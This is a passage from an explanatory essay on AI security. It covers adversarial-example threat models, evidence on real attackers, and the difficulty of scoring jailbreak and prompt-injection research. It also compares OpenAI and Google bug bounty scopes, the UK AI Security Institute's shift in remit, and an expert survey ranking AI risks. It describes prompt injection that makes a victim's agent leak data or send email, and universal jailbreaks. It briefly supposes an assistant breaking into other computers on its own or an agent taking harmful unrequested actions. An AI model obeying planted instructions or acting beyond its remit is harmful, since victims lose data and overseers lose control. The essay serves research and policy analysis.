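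An attacker may not need to alter an image. The model in the earlier example gets 50 of 1,000 ordinary photographs wrong, so an attacker can submit ordinary photographs until the model gets one wrong. Many published defences made their models slightly less accurate on ordinary images, which helps this attacker.

Gilmer and colleagues also tested a version of Madry and colleagues' defence for handwritten digits, which nobody had broken within its stated limit despite many attempts. When they ignored the limit and changed the background freely, leaving the digit readable, the model's accuracy fell to 0%. They also drew lines across the images at random angles, without using any knowledge of the model, and typically needed only six tries to cause an error.

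Neither attack refuted the defence, because both exceeded the limits it set on the attacker. The developers' claim was a good scientific claim because it was falsifiable and had survived serious attempts to falsify it. But it didn't help, say, a bank whose customers can write anything on a cheque. A threat model can therefore make a result testable without making it useful. USENIX addresses this weakness by requiring a statement of how practical an attack is.

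Ian Goodfellow, one of the co-authors, gave a partly different view in the same paper. He thought that developers should weigh ordinary and worst-case accuracy by how often they expect an attacker to be present. Suppose adversarial training lowers the ordinary accuracy of the photograph model from 95% to 88% but raises its worst-case accuracy from 25% to 60%. If a share p of the photographs comes from attackers, the retrained model makes fewer errors when

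0.88(1 − p) + 0.60p > 0.95(1 − p) + 0.25p,

which is true if p is more than one in six. In a real comparison that the paper reproduces, the threshold was 7.1%. No experiment on the model can tell developers whether attackers are that common. They need evidence about what attackers do.

### What attackers have done

The evidence so far suggests that attackers rarely use the methods that researchers study. At a July 2022 seminar in Germany on the security of machine learning, several people from industry remarked that "real attackers guess". Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, tried to find out whether this was true.

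Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm from AI, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients. They then obtained data from a security company that uses machine learning to detect phishing websites. In one month, the company's detector had given uncertain results for some 9,000 phishing pages. Most of these pages were unlike anything in its training data. The researchers looked closely at a small number of the others and found tricks that criminals had used for decades.

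They also studied Facebook's spam detector, which has four layers and uses machine learning for only part of the work. The early layers block attacks that rely on many attempts, and spammers get no immediate feedback to learn from. In much research, by contrast, the attacker faces a single model and can query it repeatedly.

Researchers often measure an attack's efficiency by the number of queries it sends to the target system. At a 2021 contest to fool a phishing detector, the winning team used the fewest queries, 320, but was the last to submit its solution. The third-placed team used 608 and was the first to submit. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing. A criminal who pays for labour might well prefer the third-placed team's method.

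Published research took little account of such costs. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed the papers that four leading security conferences accepted between 2019 and 2021, and found 88 on attacks against machine learning or defences against them. Only three gave any cost in money, and none counted the human work. Half of the 88 released their code. Naming the attacker helps other researchers only if the name has one meaning, but Apruzzese and colleagues found that the papers used basic terms differently. In some, a "white-box" attacker knows the training data, and in others the attacker does not, so two defences described as robust to white-box attacks may have been tested against different attackers.

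None of this proves that attackers never use gradients. Apruzzese and colleagues say they "cannot prove it (yet)", and investigators have no established way to tell whether a misleading web page came from calculation or luck. But *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on software that detects intruders in computer networks, still cites the lack of concrete evidence that any real intruder has used gradients to avoid detection. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, a survey of 271 practitioners, is more favourable to the research. It found that all six of the most studied kinds of attack could apply to AI systems in industrial use, but that researchers often gave the attacker information that few real attackers would have.

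Tuovinen and Halunen, in *What Is an AI Vulnerability, and Why Should We Care?*, looked for harm from any kind of attack on an AI system. In November 2023 they searched four collections of AI incidents and two of ordinary cybersecurity incidents. To qualify fully, a case had to be a real event in which somebody deliberately exploited a weakness in the AI part of a system and caused demonstrable harm. They found six:

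| Target | What the attackers did | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's chatbot Tay | Provoked it into inflammatory replies | Twitter users saw hate speech |
| Facebook's fact-checking filters | Made small changes to posts | Users saw false claims about COVID-19 |
| A Twitter bot, remoteli.io | Used prompt injection | The bot followed strangers' instructions |
| TikTok's content filters | Uploaded many versions of a suicide video | Users saw traumatic material |
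| A Chinese local tax system with face recognition | Hijacked the camera feed | $77 million in fraudulent invoices |
| PyTorch, a library for machine learning | Replaced a component with malicious code | An unknown number of people downloaded it |

The small changes to Facebook posts come closest to an adversarial example, but nothing in the table indicates that anyone computed them. The PyTorch case looks like a conventional attack on software that happens to be for AI. Another 27 incidents only partly met the conditions, and most of those were demonstrations by people who meant no harm.

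Tuovinen and Halunen conclude that the damage was probably still small, but they caution that victims may have kept quiet, reports may have gone elsewhere, and their keywords may have missed some cases. The two cybersecurity databases produced no relevant incidents, possibly because their editors do not recognise flaws in AI as security flaws. They also searched before companies used AI agents widely, so their results are poor evidence about the present risk from prompt injection.

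A supporter of this research can reply that security researchers should not wait for victims. If attackers don't use these attacks today because simpler tricks work, they may start once defenders stop the simpler tricks. This is a reasonable argument for studying unlikely attacks. But it weakens another argument for the narrow scope, that an intelligent adversary makes a risk more serious, because the added seriousness is only a prediction until such an adversary appears.

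### Language models: realistic attackers, uncertain scores

Gilmer and colleagues wanted researchers to study attackers who resemble real ones. Research on language models has moved in that direction, since people do try to jailbreak chatbots and can type anything they like. But *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that the results have become harder to define and to check. Its co-authors include Nicholas Carlini, who had helped develop the strict tests for image classifiers.

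Researchers had to limit how much an attacker could change an image because a large enough change also changes the right answer, as in the earlier swap of a cat for a dog. If a chatbot must never explain how to make a weapon, doing so is a failure whatever the user typed, so researchers have no natural limit to set and almost always allow any input. Some also let the attacker retrain the model or delete parts of it.

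Without a stated limit on what an attacker can do, researchers have trouble deciding which attacks count. For example, a user can paste in a harmful text and ask the model to repeat it. The model then produces harmful text, but the attack reveals no meaningful weakness.

Researchers also have trouble finding the strongest attack. Gradients are much less useful for text than for images because an attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter but can't make a word slightly different. Rando and colleagues report that people still find better attacks than automated methods do. The reported score for a defence is still only an upper bound on its robustness, and researchers have less idea of how far the score is above the actual robustness.

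Scoring adds another difficulty. Some evaluations count any answer other than a refusal as a successful attack, even a harmless one. If a second language model acts as the judge, a defence that filters answers with a similar model can get a nearly perfect score without being effective, because the filter and the judge miss the same harmful answers. Companies can also change the model under test or the judge without notice.

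Prompt injection is easier to score than jailbreaking. If an attacker plants text in a document to make an AI agent send an email, a tester can check whether the agent sent it. Two testers will agree on which attempts worked, although neither can be sure of having found the worst text, because the attacker can write anything. Both kinds of study have an attacker, but jailbreak results are harder for others to check because testers have to interpret whether the attacker's goal was met.

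Some researchers think the lack of rigour is justified. They consider the problem of small changes to images artificial, and say the field has become harder because it now studies real problems. Rando and colleagues partly agree. They think it is worth showing that a model can produce harmful text, even without an exact measure of harm, if the danger is clear and immediate. For scientific understanding, they recommend narrower problems with formal definitions, and they want every paper to state which of these two purposes it serves. They add that researchers who can't solve the narrow problems are unlikely to solve the broad one, and that the image problem is still open after a decade.

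### Worst-case tests without a likely attacker

A worst-case test can be useful even if no attacker is likely to appear. Carlini and colleagues recommend such tests both for finding rare failures and for measuring progress in machine learning. A model may recognise ordinary images better than people do, yet do no better than random guessing once an adversary has altered them, far worse than even a poorly informed person. This suggests that the model makes decisions very differently from people, which its score on ordinary images would not reveal.

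Gilmer and colleagues largely agree. The research that first drew attention to these errors had no security purpose, and Gilmer and colleagues suggest presenting much of the later work as a contribution to machine learning in general. They say an error is worth removing no matter who finds it. But their evidence shows limits to what researchers can learn from such a test. Goodfellow and two colleagues had proposed the small-change problem as a toy problem, hoping that its solution would carry over to other problems. By 2018, the best solutions came from training models on the same attacks used in the test, and these solutions did not seem to protect models against other kinds of change.

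This defence of worst-case tests makes it harder to justify a rule that requires an attacker. To check a worst-case score, other researchers need the data, the permitted changes and the rule for counting errors. An attacker gives researchers a reason to look for the worst change instead of the average one, and a realistic attacker helps them choose which changes to permit. But the score is calculated the same way whether or not anyone has a motive to attack.

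An auditor could apply it to the hiring assistant that ranks CVs. Here x would be a CV, the only permitted change would be swapping the applicant's name for another from a list of fifty, and an error would be any swap that moves the applicant by more than five places. Researchers who work with images can report only an upper bound on robustness, but the auditor can try all fifty names and report the exact worst case for that list.

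## Company bug bounties: which AI flaws are paid for

A company that accepts a report of a flaw usually has to pay the person who sent it, and its engineers then have to repair the flaw, whereas a conference doesn't have to fix anything when it accepts a paper on an attack. AI companies therefore have their own practical reasons to keep the scope of their bug bounties narrow. OpenAI and Google have published their scopes.

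### From report to repair

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for reporting flaws. The company publishes a scope, which lists the products people may test and the kinds of flaw it will pay for. When someone reports a flaw, the company's staff try to reproduce it. If they succeed, they rate its severity, pay the reporter accordingly and ask the team behind the product to fix it.

OpenAI runs its security bounty through Bugcrowd, a company that hosts such programmes. Most reports get an initial rating from Bugcrowd's standard list, but OpenAI can change the rating according to how likely and how damaging an attack would be. OpenAI promises to respond promptly, fix confirmed flaws in good time, and credit the first person to report a flaw that leads to a change. In return, testers keep the details confidential until OpenAI lets them publish, which it aims to do within 90 days.

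Under Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, staff set payments by rating the probability and the impact of an attack as high, medium or low. A flaw rated high on both earned up to $13,337, one rated medium on both earned $1,337, and one rated low on both earned only a public credit. Impact depended partly on how many users were at risk. Probability was lower if the attacker first had to get hold of the victim's device.

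### What OpenAI and Google excluded in 2023

When OpenAI opened its bug bounty in April 2023, it excluded problems with the content of a model's answers unless they had an additional, directly verifiable security impact. OpenAI's reason, as TechTarget quoted it at the time, was that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs". OpenAI added that they could not be fixed directly and often required substantial research. It would not pay for jailbreaks, malicious code that a model wrote on request, or hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact.

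By contrast, a tester who got a program to run outside the sandbox, the sealed-off area where ChatGPT runs programs, would have found a specific flaw that an engineer could fix.

Google published criteria for AI flaws in October 2023, and most of them depended on whether the flaw affected someone other than the tester. It would pay for prompt injections that victims could not see and that changed their accounts, and for injections into tools whose answers people used to make decisions that directly affected victims. Stealing a confidential model or extracting sensitive training data also qualified. Google would not pay for jailbreaks or false answers in the tester's own session, or for harmful uses that were already possible with other tools.

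If the hiring assistant from the earlier example were a Google product, the applicant's hidden line of text would probably have qualified, because it changed a decision that affected the other applicants. The fake job offers would not have qualified, because the employee produced them in their own session. The assistant's tendency to rank women below men fitted none of the categories. Google also accepted AI flaws outside its list, but only if they were clearly security or abuse issues.

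About a year later, Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* gave three reasons for excluding jailbreaks. First, a jailbreak usually affects only the user's own session, so its impact is hard to assess. Second, staff can't easily tell whether two jailbreaks are the same, which matters because Google pays only the first person to report a flaw. The third reason, and the only one about whether a flaw can be fixed, is that there may be infinitely many jailbreaks for any model, so preventing them all may not be feasible.

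In the first year, Google received over 140 AI bug reports that it accepted for review. About one in six led a product team to take action, a rate similar to that of its other bounties. Google paid out more than $50,000.

But these flaws were difficult to reproduce. Closely related models can answer differently, a model's behaviour can change when Google adjusts it, and the same input may not give the same answer twice. If an attack fails, staff can't tell whether they made a mistake, the report was wrong, or the attack works only once in a hundred attempts. They would need about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing such an attack succeed at least once.

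### Google's separate AI programme

Google opened a dedicated bounty for AI in October 2025. By then it had already paid over $430,000 for AI-related flaws, according to its announcement, *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025). That is a small part of its bounty spending, which was over $17 million in 2025 alone (Google, *VRP 2025 Year in Review*).

The highest base reward in Google's AI programme is $20,000, for an attack that changes a victim's account or data in a flagship product such as Search. Multipliers can raise it to $30,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*.

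Google's programme excludes prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues (a model behaving in ways its developer didn't intend), according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. But it pays the most for flaws that let an attacker change a victim's data, and prompt injection is an obvious way to do that. The exclusion therefore seems to apply to direct prompt injection, where users type hostile instructions into their own sessions, and to injections that affect only what the model writes.

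Google told researchers that a reward programme was not "the right format" for content problems. Kotsovinos and Flynn explain that each product's feedback function records the model version and the user's context, which safety staff need to diagnose a problem. They then fix it through long-term safety training for the whole model.

This reasoning is more specific than OpenAI's 2023 argument, and it addresses the difficulty of reproducing flaws. But it only justifies collecting the right data and doesn't explain why Google won't pay. Google could ask for the same data in a paid report, and a year earlier it had said it would look for ways to collect such data safely.

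### OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, clause by clause

OpenAI (2026) launched a public Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March for abuse and safety risks that don't count as security vulnerabilities. Despite the name, most of the programme concerns people who attack or abuse OpenAI's products.

The first clause covers text from a third party that takes over a victim's agent and makes it do something harmful or leak sensitive information. OpenAI requires that the behaviour be "reproducible at least 50% of the time". This makes reports easy to check, because an attack that works half the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. Measuring whether an attack meets the 50% threshold takes more work, and OpenAI's announcement doesn't set a number of attempts. In a test of ten attempts, an attack with a true success rate of 40% has about a 37% chance of succeeding at least five times.

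The threshold is a poor guide to harm. If a criminal emails a million people whose agents read their mail, and the planted text works on 1% of the agents, the criminal has 10,000 victims from a flaw that is far below the threshold.

OpenAI also pays for reports that one of its agents performs a forbidden action on OpenAI's own website at scale, or takes some other potentially harmful action. Reports of the second kind must show "plausible and material harm", but the clause covering them doesn't mention an attacker. A report of an agent deleting a user's files by mistake might therefore qualify, whereas a paper submitted to USENIX Security about the same mistake would have no attacker to name. OpenAI may read the clause more narrowly, since it says the programme aims to protect against misuse and abuse.

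Other clauses protect the company. OpenAI pays for reports of model answers that reveal proprietary information about how its models reason, although its 2023 bounty excluded the content of answers almost entirely. It also pays for reports of ways to evade a ban or get around its controls on automated use. Flaws that give users access to data or features beyond their permissions belong in the security bounty, and staff can move reports between the two programmes.

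OpenAI considers any other flaw case by case if the researcher identifies a direct path to user harm and "actionable, discrete remediation steps". In 2023 OpenAI treated the lack of a discrete fix as a reason to exclude safety issues in general. Now a researcher can try to show that a particular issue has one, but this is hard for an outsider who can't see inside the product. An auditor could easily reproduce the hiring assistant's bias but might not know which change would remove it. The rejected applicants also may not count as users, since the employer is the one using the assistant.

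General jailbreaks remain out of scope. OpenAI's examples are jailbreaks that make a model use rude language or return information that is easy to find with a search engine.

The highest reward in OpenAI's safety bounty is $7,500, for severe and consistently reproducible flaws reported with clear recommendations for dealing with them, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. In *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty*, Quinn counted two rewards averaging $500 in the programme's first few days. The security bounty had paid an average of $590.95 over the previous three months, so typical payments were similar, although two rewards are a very small sample.

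The highest payments are much further apart. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security bounty's maximum rose from $100,000 in March to $172,000 with bonuses by November.

### The biology bounty

OpenAI does pay for some jailbreaks. OpenAI (2026) announced on 9 July that its bounty for jailbreaks related to biological risks would become a permanent private programme, and raised the reward from $25,000 to $50,000. To earn it, a researcher must beat OpenAI's preset challenge with a universal jailbreak, a single method that works across many forbidden requests. OpenAI may pay smaller amounts for partial success. Researchers must apply, and those accepted sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks in 2025, according to Quinn.

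So OpenAI treats the same kind of flaw differently according to the harm it could cause:

| Flaw | OpenAI security bounty | Google AI bounty | OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | OpenAI biology bounty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted text makes a victim's agent leak private data | In scope if someone can verify the security impact | In scope | In scope if it works at least half the time | Out of scope |
| A jailbreak makes a chatbot use rude language | Out of scope | Out of scope | Out of scope | Out of scope |
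| A universal jailbreak defeats biological safeguards | Out of scope | Out of scope | Out of scope | $50,000 |
| A hiring assistant ranks women below men | Out of scope | Out of scope | Probably out of scope | Out of scope |

OpenAI's biology bounty avoids most of the difficulties that Google described. OpenAI has already decided which harm matters, so staff don't have to assess the impact of each report from scratch. The fixed challenge makes success easier to judge than in most jailbreak research, and researchers can't win the full reward with a trick that works on only one request. OpenAI also limits the number of reports by selecting who can take part.

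These advantages come from the programme's design, whether or not jailbreaks are easier to fix in biology than elsewhere. OpenAI doesn't claim that they are. The argument that limited money should go to the most serious risks better explains the exception.

### Does a flaw need a discrete fix?

A company can use a report of a flaw even if it can't repair the flaw directly. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that developers could use such reports to make later models safer or to decide whether to suspend a dangerous model.

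Google's bounty for abuse is a useful comparison because it pays for problems that have no simple fix. Google says that abuse risks are often "inherent to product features", so it may need to add protections and leave the feature in place. For example, it would pay for a method of posting many fake reviews on Google Maps without detection, but not for a report that a particular restaurant probably has fake reviews.

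A jailbreak bounty could make the same distinction, paying for a general weakness but not for each wording that exploits it. After its first year of offering AI rewards, Google planned to give selected researchers grants to study jailbreaks, partly to learn how to classify their impact and recognise duplicates.

Prompt injection is another difficult case for the argument. Researchers have broken many published defences against it, yet both companies pay for injections that harm a victim. An engineer can often make one product safer, for instance by having an agent ask the user before it sends an email, but the model may still follow planted instructions elsewhere. Similarly, a developer can filter out a particular jailbreak without solving the general problem. Harm to someone other than the tester explains the companies' choices better than the existence of a complete fix.

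That is still an imperfect guide. Google is right that a rude answer in a tester's own session harms almost nobody, but criminals can use a jailbreak in their own sessions to write messages that harm other people, as in the example of the fake job offers. Google would answer that people can already write such messages without AI. That is a fair point about a single message, but a weaker one if the assistant makes it easy to write two hundred convincing ones.

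The companies' strongest argument is the amount of work it takes to review reports. Google's *Expanding Transparency* says there are 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023, and that the average length of reports has tripled as researchers use AI to find flaws and write about them. In October 2026, Markovic's *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* reported that Google had stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in that programme because a surge of invalid AI-generated submissions had overwhelmed its reviewers.

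A bounty for every undesirable chatbot answer would probably attract far more reports, and most would be hard to compare. But a programme for conventional software flaws also received a flood of reports, so excluding problems with model content isn't enough to keep the workload manageable. Companies can still afford a small bounty for one well-defined harm, such as the one Twitter ran for bias in its image-cropping software.

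### A reporting system for every kind of flaw

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes separating who may report a flaw from what kind of flaw it is. In 2025, Longpre and several co-authors had argued for a broad definition of flaws, and the new paper presents a working system based on it. The system accepts reports of any condition or behaviour that allows a breach of a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects, even if the policy is implicit.

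The form begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the system directs the reporter to the appropriate authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal. The other two answers determine which further questions the reporter sees and where the report can go. A flaw can therefore be reported even if it doesn't involve an attacker.

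An auditor could use the form to report the hiring assistant's bias as an incident that has already harmed people. Only six fields are required, and the auditor can send the finished report to several developers, public agencies and databases at once. This is useful when a flaw affects models from more than one company, because a researcher may currently have to fill in a different form for each.

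The proposed system pays nobody and doesn't oblige anyone to fix flaws, so it doesn't refute the companies' argument about payment. A company could accept every report through it and still pay only for a narrow set of flaws. Its designers also admit that deciding what counts as a flaw involves value judgements about how AI should behave, and companies keep the scope of their bounties narrow partly to avoid disputes over such judgements.

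They consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and had security researchers test early versions using flaws they had already found. They have not yet measured whether the system produces more reports or faster repairs. A broad form might add to the workload that led Google to suspend part of a bounty, although better-structured reports should be quicker to sort.

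### What happens to an excluded report

Under its security rules, OpenAI takes reports about model behaviour through a separate form and does not pay for them. OpenAI says its researchers can use these reports to improve its models, and its legal protection for good-faith testers also covers this kind of research. In rare cases it may reward an academic paper on model safety. Google directs such reports to the product's feedback function.

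Excluded reports are less likely to leave a public record. OpenAI (2025) does not give jailbreaks, hallucinations or policy bypasses CVE numbers, which identify entries in the main public list of software vulnerabilities. It generally doesn't assign them to flaws on its own servers either, so the practical loss is limited. Once it has fixed a flaw, Google will automatically publish the report if it was submitted on or after 1 December 2026 and earned at least $10,000 from its main bounty. A report that earns nothing can't qualify, though the researcher may still be free to publish it.

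Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems, including two run by OpenAI. They found that OpenAI's security bounty had arrangements for public disclosure and for coordination with other organisations, but its form for reporting harmful content had neither. They also found little evidence that AI developers in general publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors.

About one in six of the AI flaw reports that Google accepted for review in the program's first year led to action. In their published explanations, neither Google nor OpenAI gives a comparable figure for reports excluded from their bounties, or says how many of these they receive or how long they take to respond. Outsiders therefore can't check the companies' claim that feedback forms handle these problems better than a bounty would.

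## The UK AI Safety Institute becomes the AI Security Institute

In February 2025 the British government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias. Researchers whom one conference or company turns away can often try another, but this is Britain's only government institute that specialises in testing the most advanced AI models before release.

### The remits of 2023 and 2025

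Rishi Sunak's government set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 with a remit that ranged from social harms such as bias and misinformation to the extreme possibility that people might lose control of AI.

Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the next government, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's press release that day, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, describes a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications". Its examples are chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The department also announced a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry, on subjects such as the use of AI to make child sexual abuse images.

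In all four examples, someone intends harm, usually by using an AI system against other people. Most of this work would count as safety under the test of direction, so the government's usage is closer to the test of intent.

The new remit also goes further than that test. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science and technology committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious people, and that the government could not ignore them. Lin and colleagues class such risks from models as safety issues. The new remit therefore kept the most extreme risk in the old one and dropped an everyday social harm, although neither requires a human attacker.

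### The government's reasons

Kyle argued in the letter that Britain could not seize the opportunities of AI without reducing its risks, and that the AI capabilities most relevant to national security had clearly grown over the previous 18 months. He also said the change matched what the public expected of such an institute, though he cited no survey.

At the same time, Kyle played down how much was changing. He said in the press release that the institute's work "won't change", and in *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025), a written statement to Parliament on 24 February, that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on".

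Kyle told Parliament that the team's work did not "centre on" bias. This is hard to reconcile with the 2023 remit, which named bias and misinformation. The press release also suggests a change, saying that protecting national security and protecting citizens from crime would "become founding principles" of the British approach from that day. But Kyle's statement could still be true if the institute gave bias only some of its time. On that reading, the government changed the published remit more than the daily work.

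Kyle added that his department dealt with bias in other ways. Its Fairness Innovation Challenge supports "socio-technical" remedies for discrimination, which address the people and organisations around a system as well as the software. The department also works on AI assurance, which Kyle described as ensuring that the whole economy adopts AI safely and responsibly. Neither document includes a budget for these programmes or any information on whether their staff can test a model before its release.

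### Objections to dropping bias

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies how AI affects people and society, objected that the government had explicitly cut bias out of the AI Security Institute's work. It also thought the government had not made clear who would deal with harms it had earlier promised to tackle. Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, called the change a downgrade of ethics and argued that public trust in AI depends on transparency as well as security.

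The AI Now Institute, an American research group, objected over defence. The renamed institute was to work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence. The *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) described this partnership as a sign that the government was turning to the use of advanced AI in defence and national security. It warned that such systems can themselves threaten national security because they are vulnerable to cyber-attacks. This objection is itself about security, since a ministry that relies on a vulnerable model gives its enemies a new target. However, Kyle described the joint work as assessing what AI systems can do in science that has both peaceful and military uses. A ministry can assess a model without adopting it, and a good assessment could stop it from buying a vulnerable one.

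The government's best reply on bias is that judging it involves disputed values. Kyle said that the team's work did not centre on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination". If a state institute marked chatbots down for slanted answers about immigration, it would be taking political sides, and companies might reasonably refuse to show it their models. But that reply doesn't apply to the earlier audit of the hiring assistant, which requires no view on immigration.

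Andrew Gamino-Cheong, co-founder of the AI governance company Trustible, makes a similar point in a TechTarget article. He says an employer who asks a model whom to hire will still face serious ethical and legal questions, even if the model resists jailbreaks, prompt injections and data leaks.

A supporter could also defend dividing the work between the institute and other bodies. The institute's rarest asset is its access to unreleased models, and its staff can draw on the intelligence agencies' knowledge of weapons. Auditing a hiring assistant for bias requires neither, so another body can do it once the product is on sale. This is a good reason not to make bias the institute's first priority, but a weaker reason to exclude it, because a bias in one underlying model can spread to every product built on it, and the developer is best placed to correct it before that happens.

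### The institute's work since the change

The institute has done the work on weapons and cyber-attacks that the announcement promised. In December 2025 it published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, based on two years of tests. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, models completed under 9% of apprentice-level cyber tasks in 2023 and around 50% in 2025. In 2025 a model also completed an expert-level task for the first time, one requiring up to ten years of experience.

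The institute had estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete without human direction was doubling about every eight months. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that by February the institute had cut that estimate to under five months, and that the strongest models released since then were improving even faster.

In biology and chemistry, models outperformed PhD-level researchers on tests of knowledge. They also helped people without expertise succeed at laboratory work they could not do before. The second result matters more for the risk of weapons, because an attacker who knows the theory can still fail in the lab.

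These tests measure what a malicious user could gain. The institute also attacks the models itself. Its testers took minutes to find a universal jailbreak in one generation of models and several hours in the next, which the department calls a roughly 40-fold improvement. They still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested. The 40-fold figure depends on the testers' skill, as do the scores for image classifiers.

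Safeguards of this kind protect less if an attacker can download a model and remove them. The AI Security Institute reports on its website that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, perform about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

Some of the institute's other work covers harms that don't need a human attacker. The institute says it studies the "impacts" of advanced AI as well as its capabilities, and it has published a study in *Science* of what makes conversational AI persuasive. A foreign government could use a persuasive chatbot to mislead voters, but a company could also build one because customers like a confident assistant, and researchers would measure the change in people's opinions the same way in both cases. The study's subject is close to misinformation, which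 was in the 2023 remit but isn't mentioned in Kyle's letter or statement.

In July 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project, a research fund of over £15 million whose partners include Canada's AI safety institute, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* says the fund will pay for research on how to keep AI systems following human goals and open to human oversight as they become more capable. Kyle said that alignment had been central to the institute's work "since day one". The institute also tests whether AI agents take harmful actions that nobody asked for.

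| Work | Is there a human attacker? |
|---|---|
| Cyber tests | Yes, a criminal or hostile state that uses the model, though a model acting alone could use the same skills |
| Biology and chemistry tests | Yes, someone who wants a weapon |
| Jailbreak tests | Yes, a user who attacks the model's safeguards |
| Criminal misuse | Yes, for example a fraudster or an abuser |
| Persuasion | Sometimes |
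| Alignment research | No |

The institute therefore treats the worst form of harm without a human attacker as a security matter. The hypothetical hiring assistant would fall within its remit if an employee used it to write fraudulent job offers, or if it began breaking into other computers on its own. If the assistant ranked women below men, another part of the department would be responsible. Neither the break-ins nor the biased ranking involves a human attacker, so the government has to justify treating them differently with its other argument, that the institute should concentrate on the most serious risks.

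### Which risks do experts consider the gravest?

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Queensland, allows a partial check of that argument. The study surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries using the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

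The experts considered 24 kinds of AI risk. For each one within their expertise, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm that it might cause by 2030, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, a loss of $100 billion or more, or something comparable, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy. They scored each risk twice, once assuming that governments and companies carried on as they were, and once assuming that they took practical, cost-effective measures.

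Without new measures, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. These nine are among them:

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe without new measures | Chance with practical measures | Does it require a human attacker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | No, accident or misalignment is enough |
| Weapons and cyber-attacks | 21.0% | 12% | Yes |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% | No |
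| Misalignment | About 17% | 9% | No |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% | No |
| Failure of governance | About 14% | 5–10% | No |
| False information | 12.8% | 5–10% | No |
| Environmental harm | Over 10% | 12% | No |
| Inequality and unemployment | Over 10% | 11% | No |

The last column follows from the study's definitions. Saeri and colleagues put a risk under weapons and cyber-attacks only if a human deliberately uses AI to do harm. The false information category covers what AI systems spread inadvertently, and deliberate disinformation has its own category.

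Under the same definitions, only four of the 24 categories require someone who means harm: weapons and cyber-attacks, disinformation and surveillance, fraud, and attacks on AI systems. Even if all four were among the 18 risks with at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, the other 14 could still occur without an attacker.

The percentages deserve caution. Saeri and colleagues point out that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with a record of accuracy do, and that the experts who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried. Forecasting tournaments have put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%, though under a stricter definition, such as 800 million deaths. Only 34 of the 272 experts said they had expertise in environmental harm, the lowest number for any risk.

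The order of the risks is probably more reliable than the numbers, but it is also uncertain. The study's 95% intervals for weapons and cyber-attacks (15.1% to 27.5%) and concentration of power (12.1% to 24.8%) overlap substantially, so the experts' answers barely separate the two.

The top level of harm also combines very different outcomes, since a risk can reach it by costing $100 billion without killing anyone. Unemployment may do that more easily than a biological weapon.

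Some of the categories in the table are causes of harm more than harms. A race between developers, for example, would probably lead to catastrophe through a weapon or an out-of-control system, which the institute already studies. A defender of the institute's remit could fairly remove competition and governance failure from the table. That would still leave concentration of power, false information, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment, which involve no attacker and fall outside the priorities Kyle listed.

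The study gives the government some support. When all the experts chose the three risks that worried them most, 26.8% included weapons and cyber-attacks, more than chose any other risk. The institute also works on dangerous capabilities and misalignment, so it covers three of the four risks with the highest percentages in the table.

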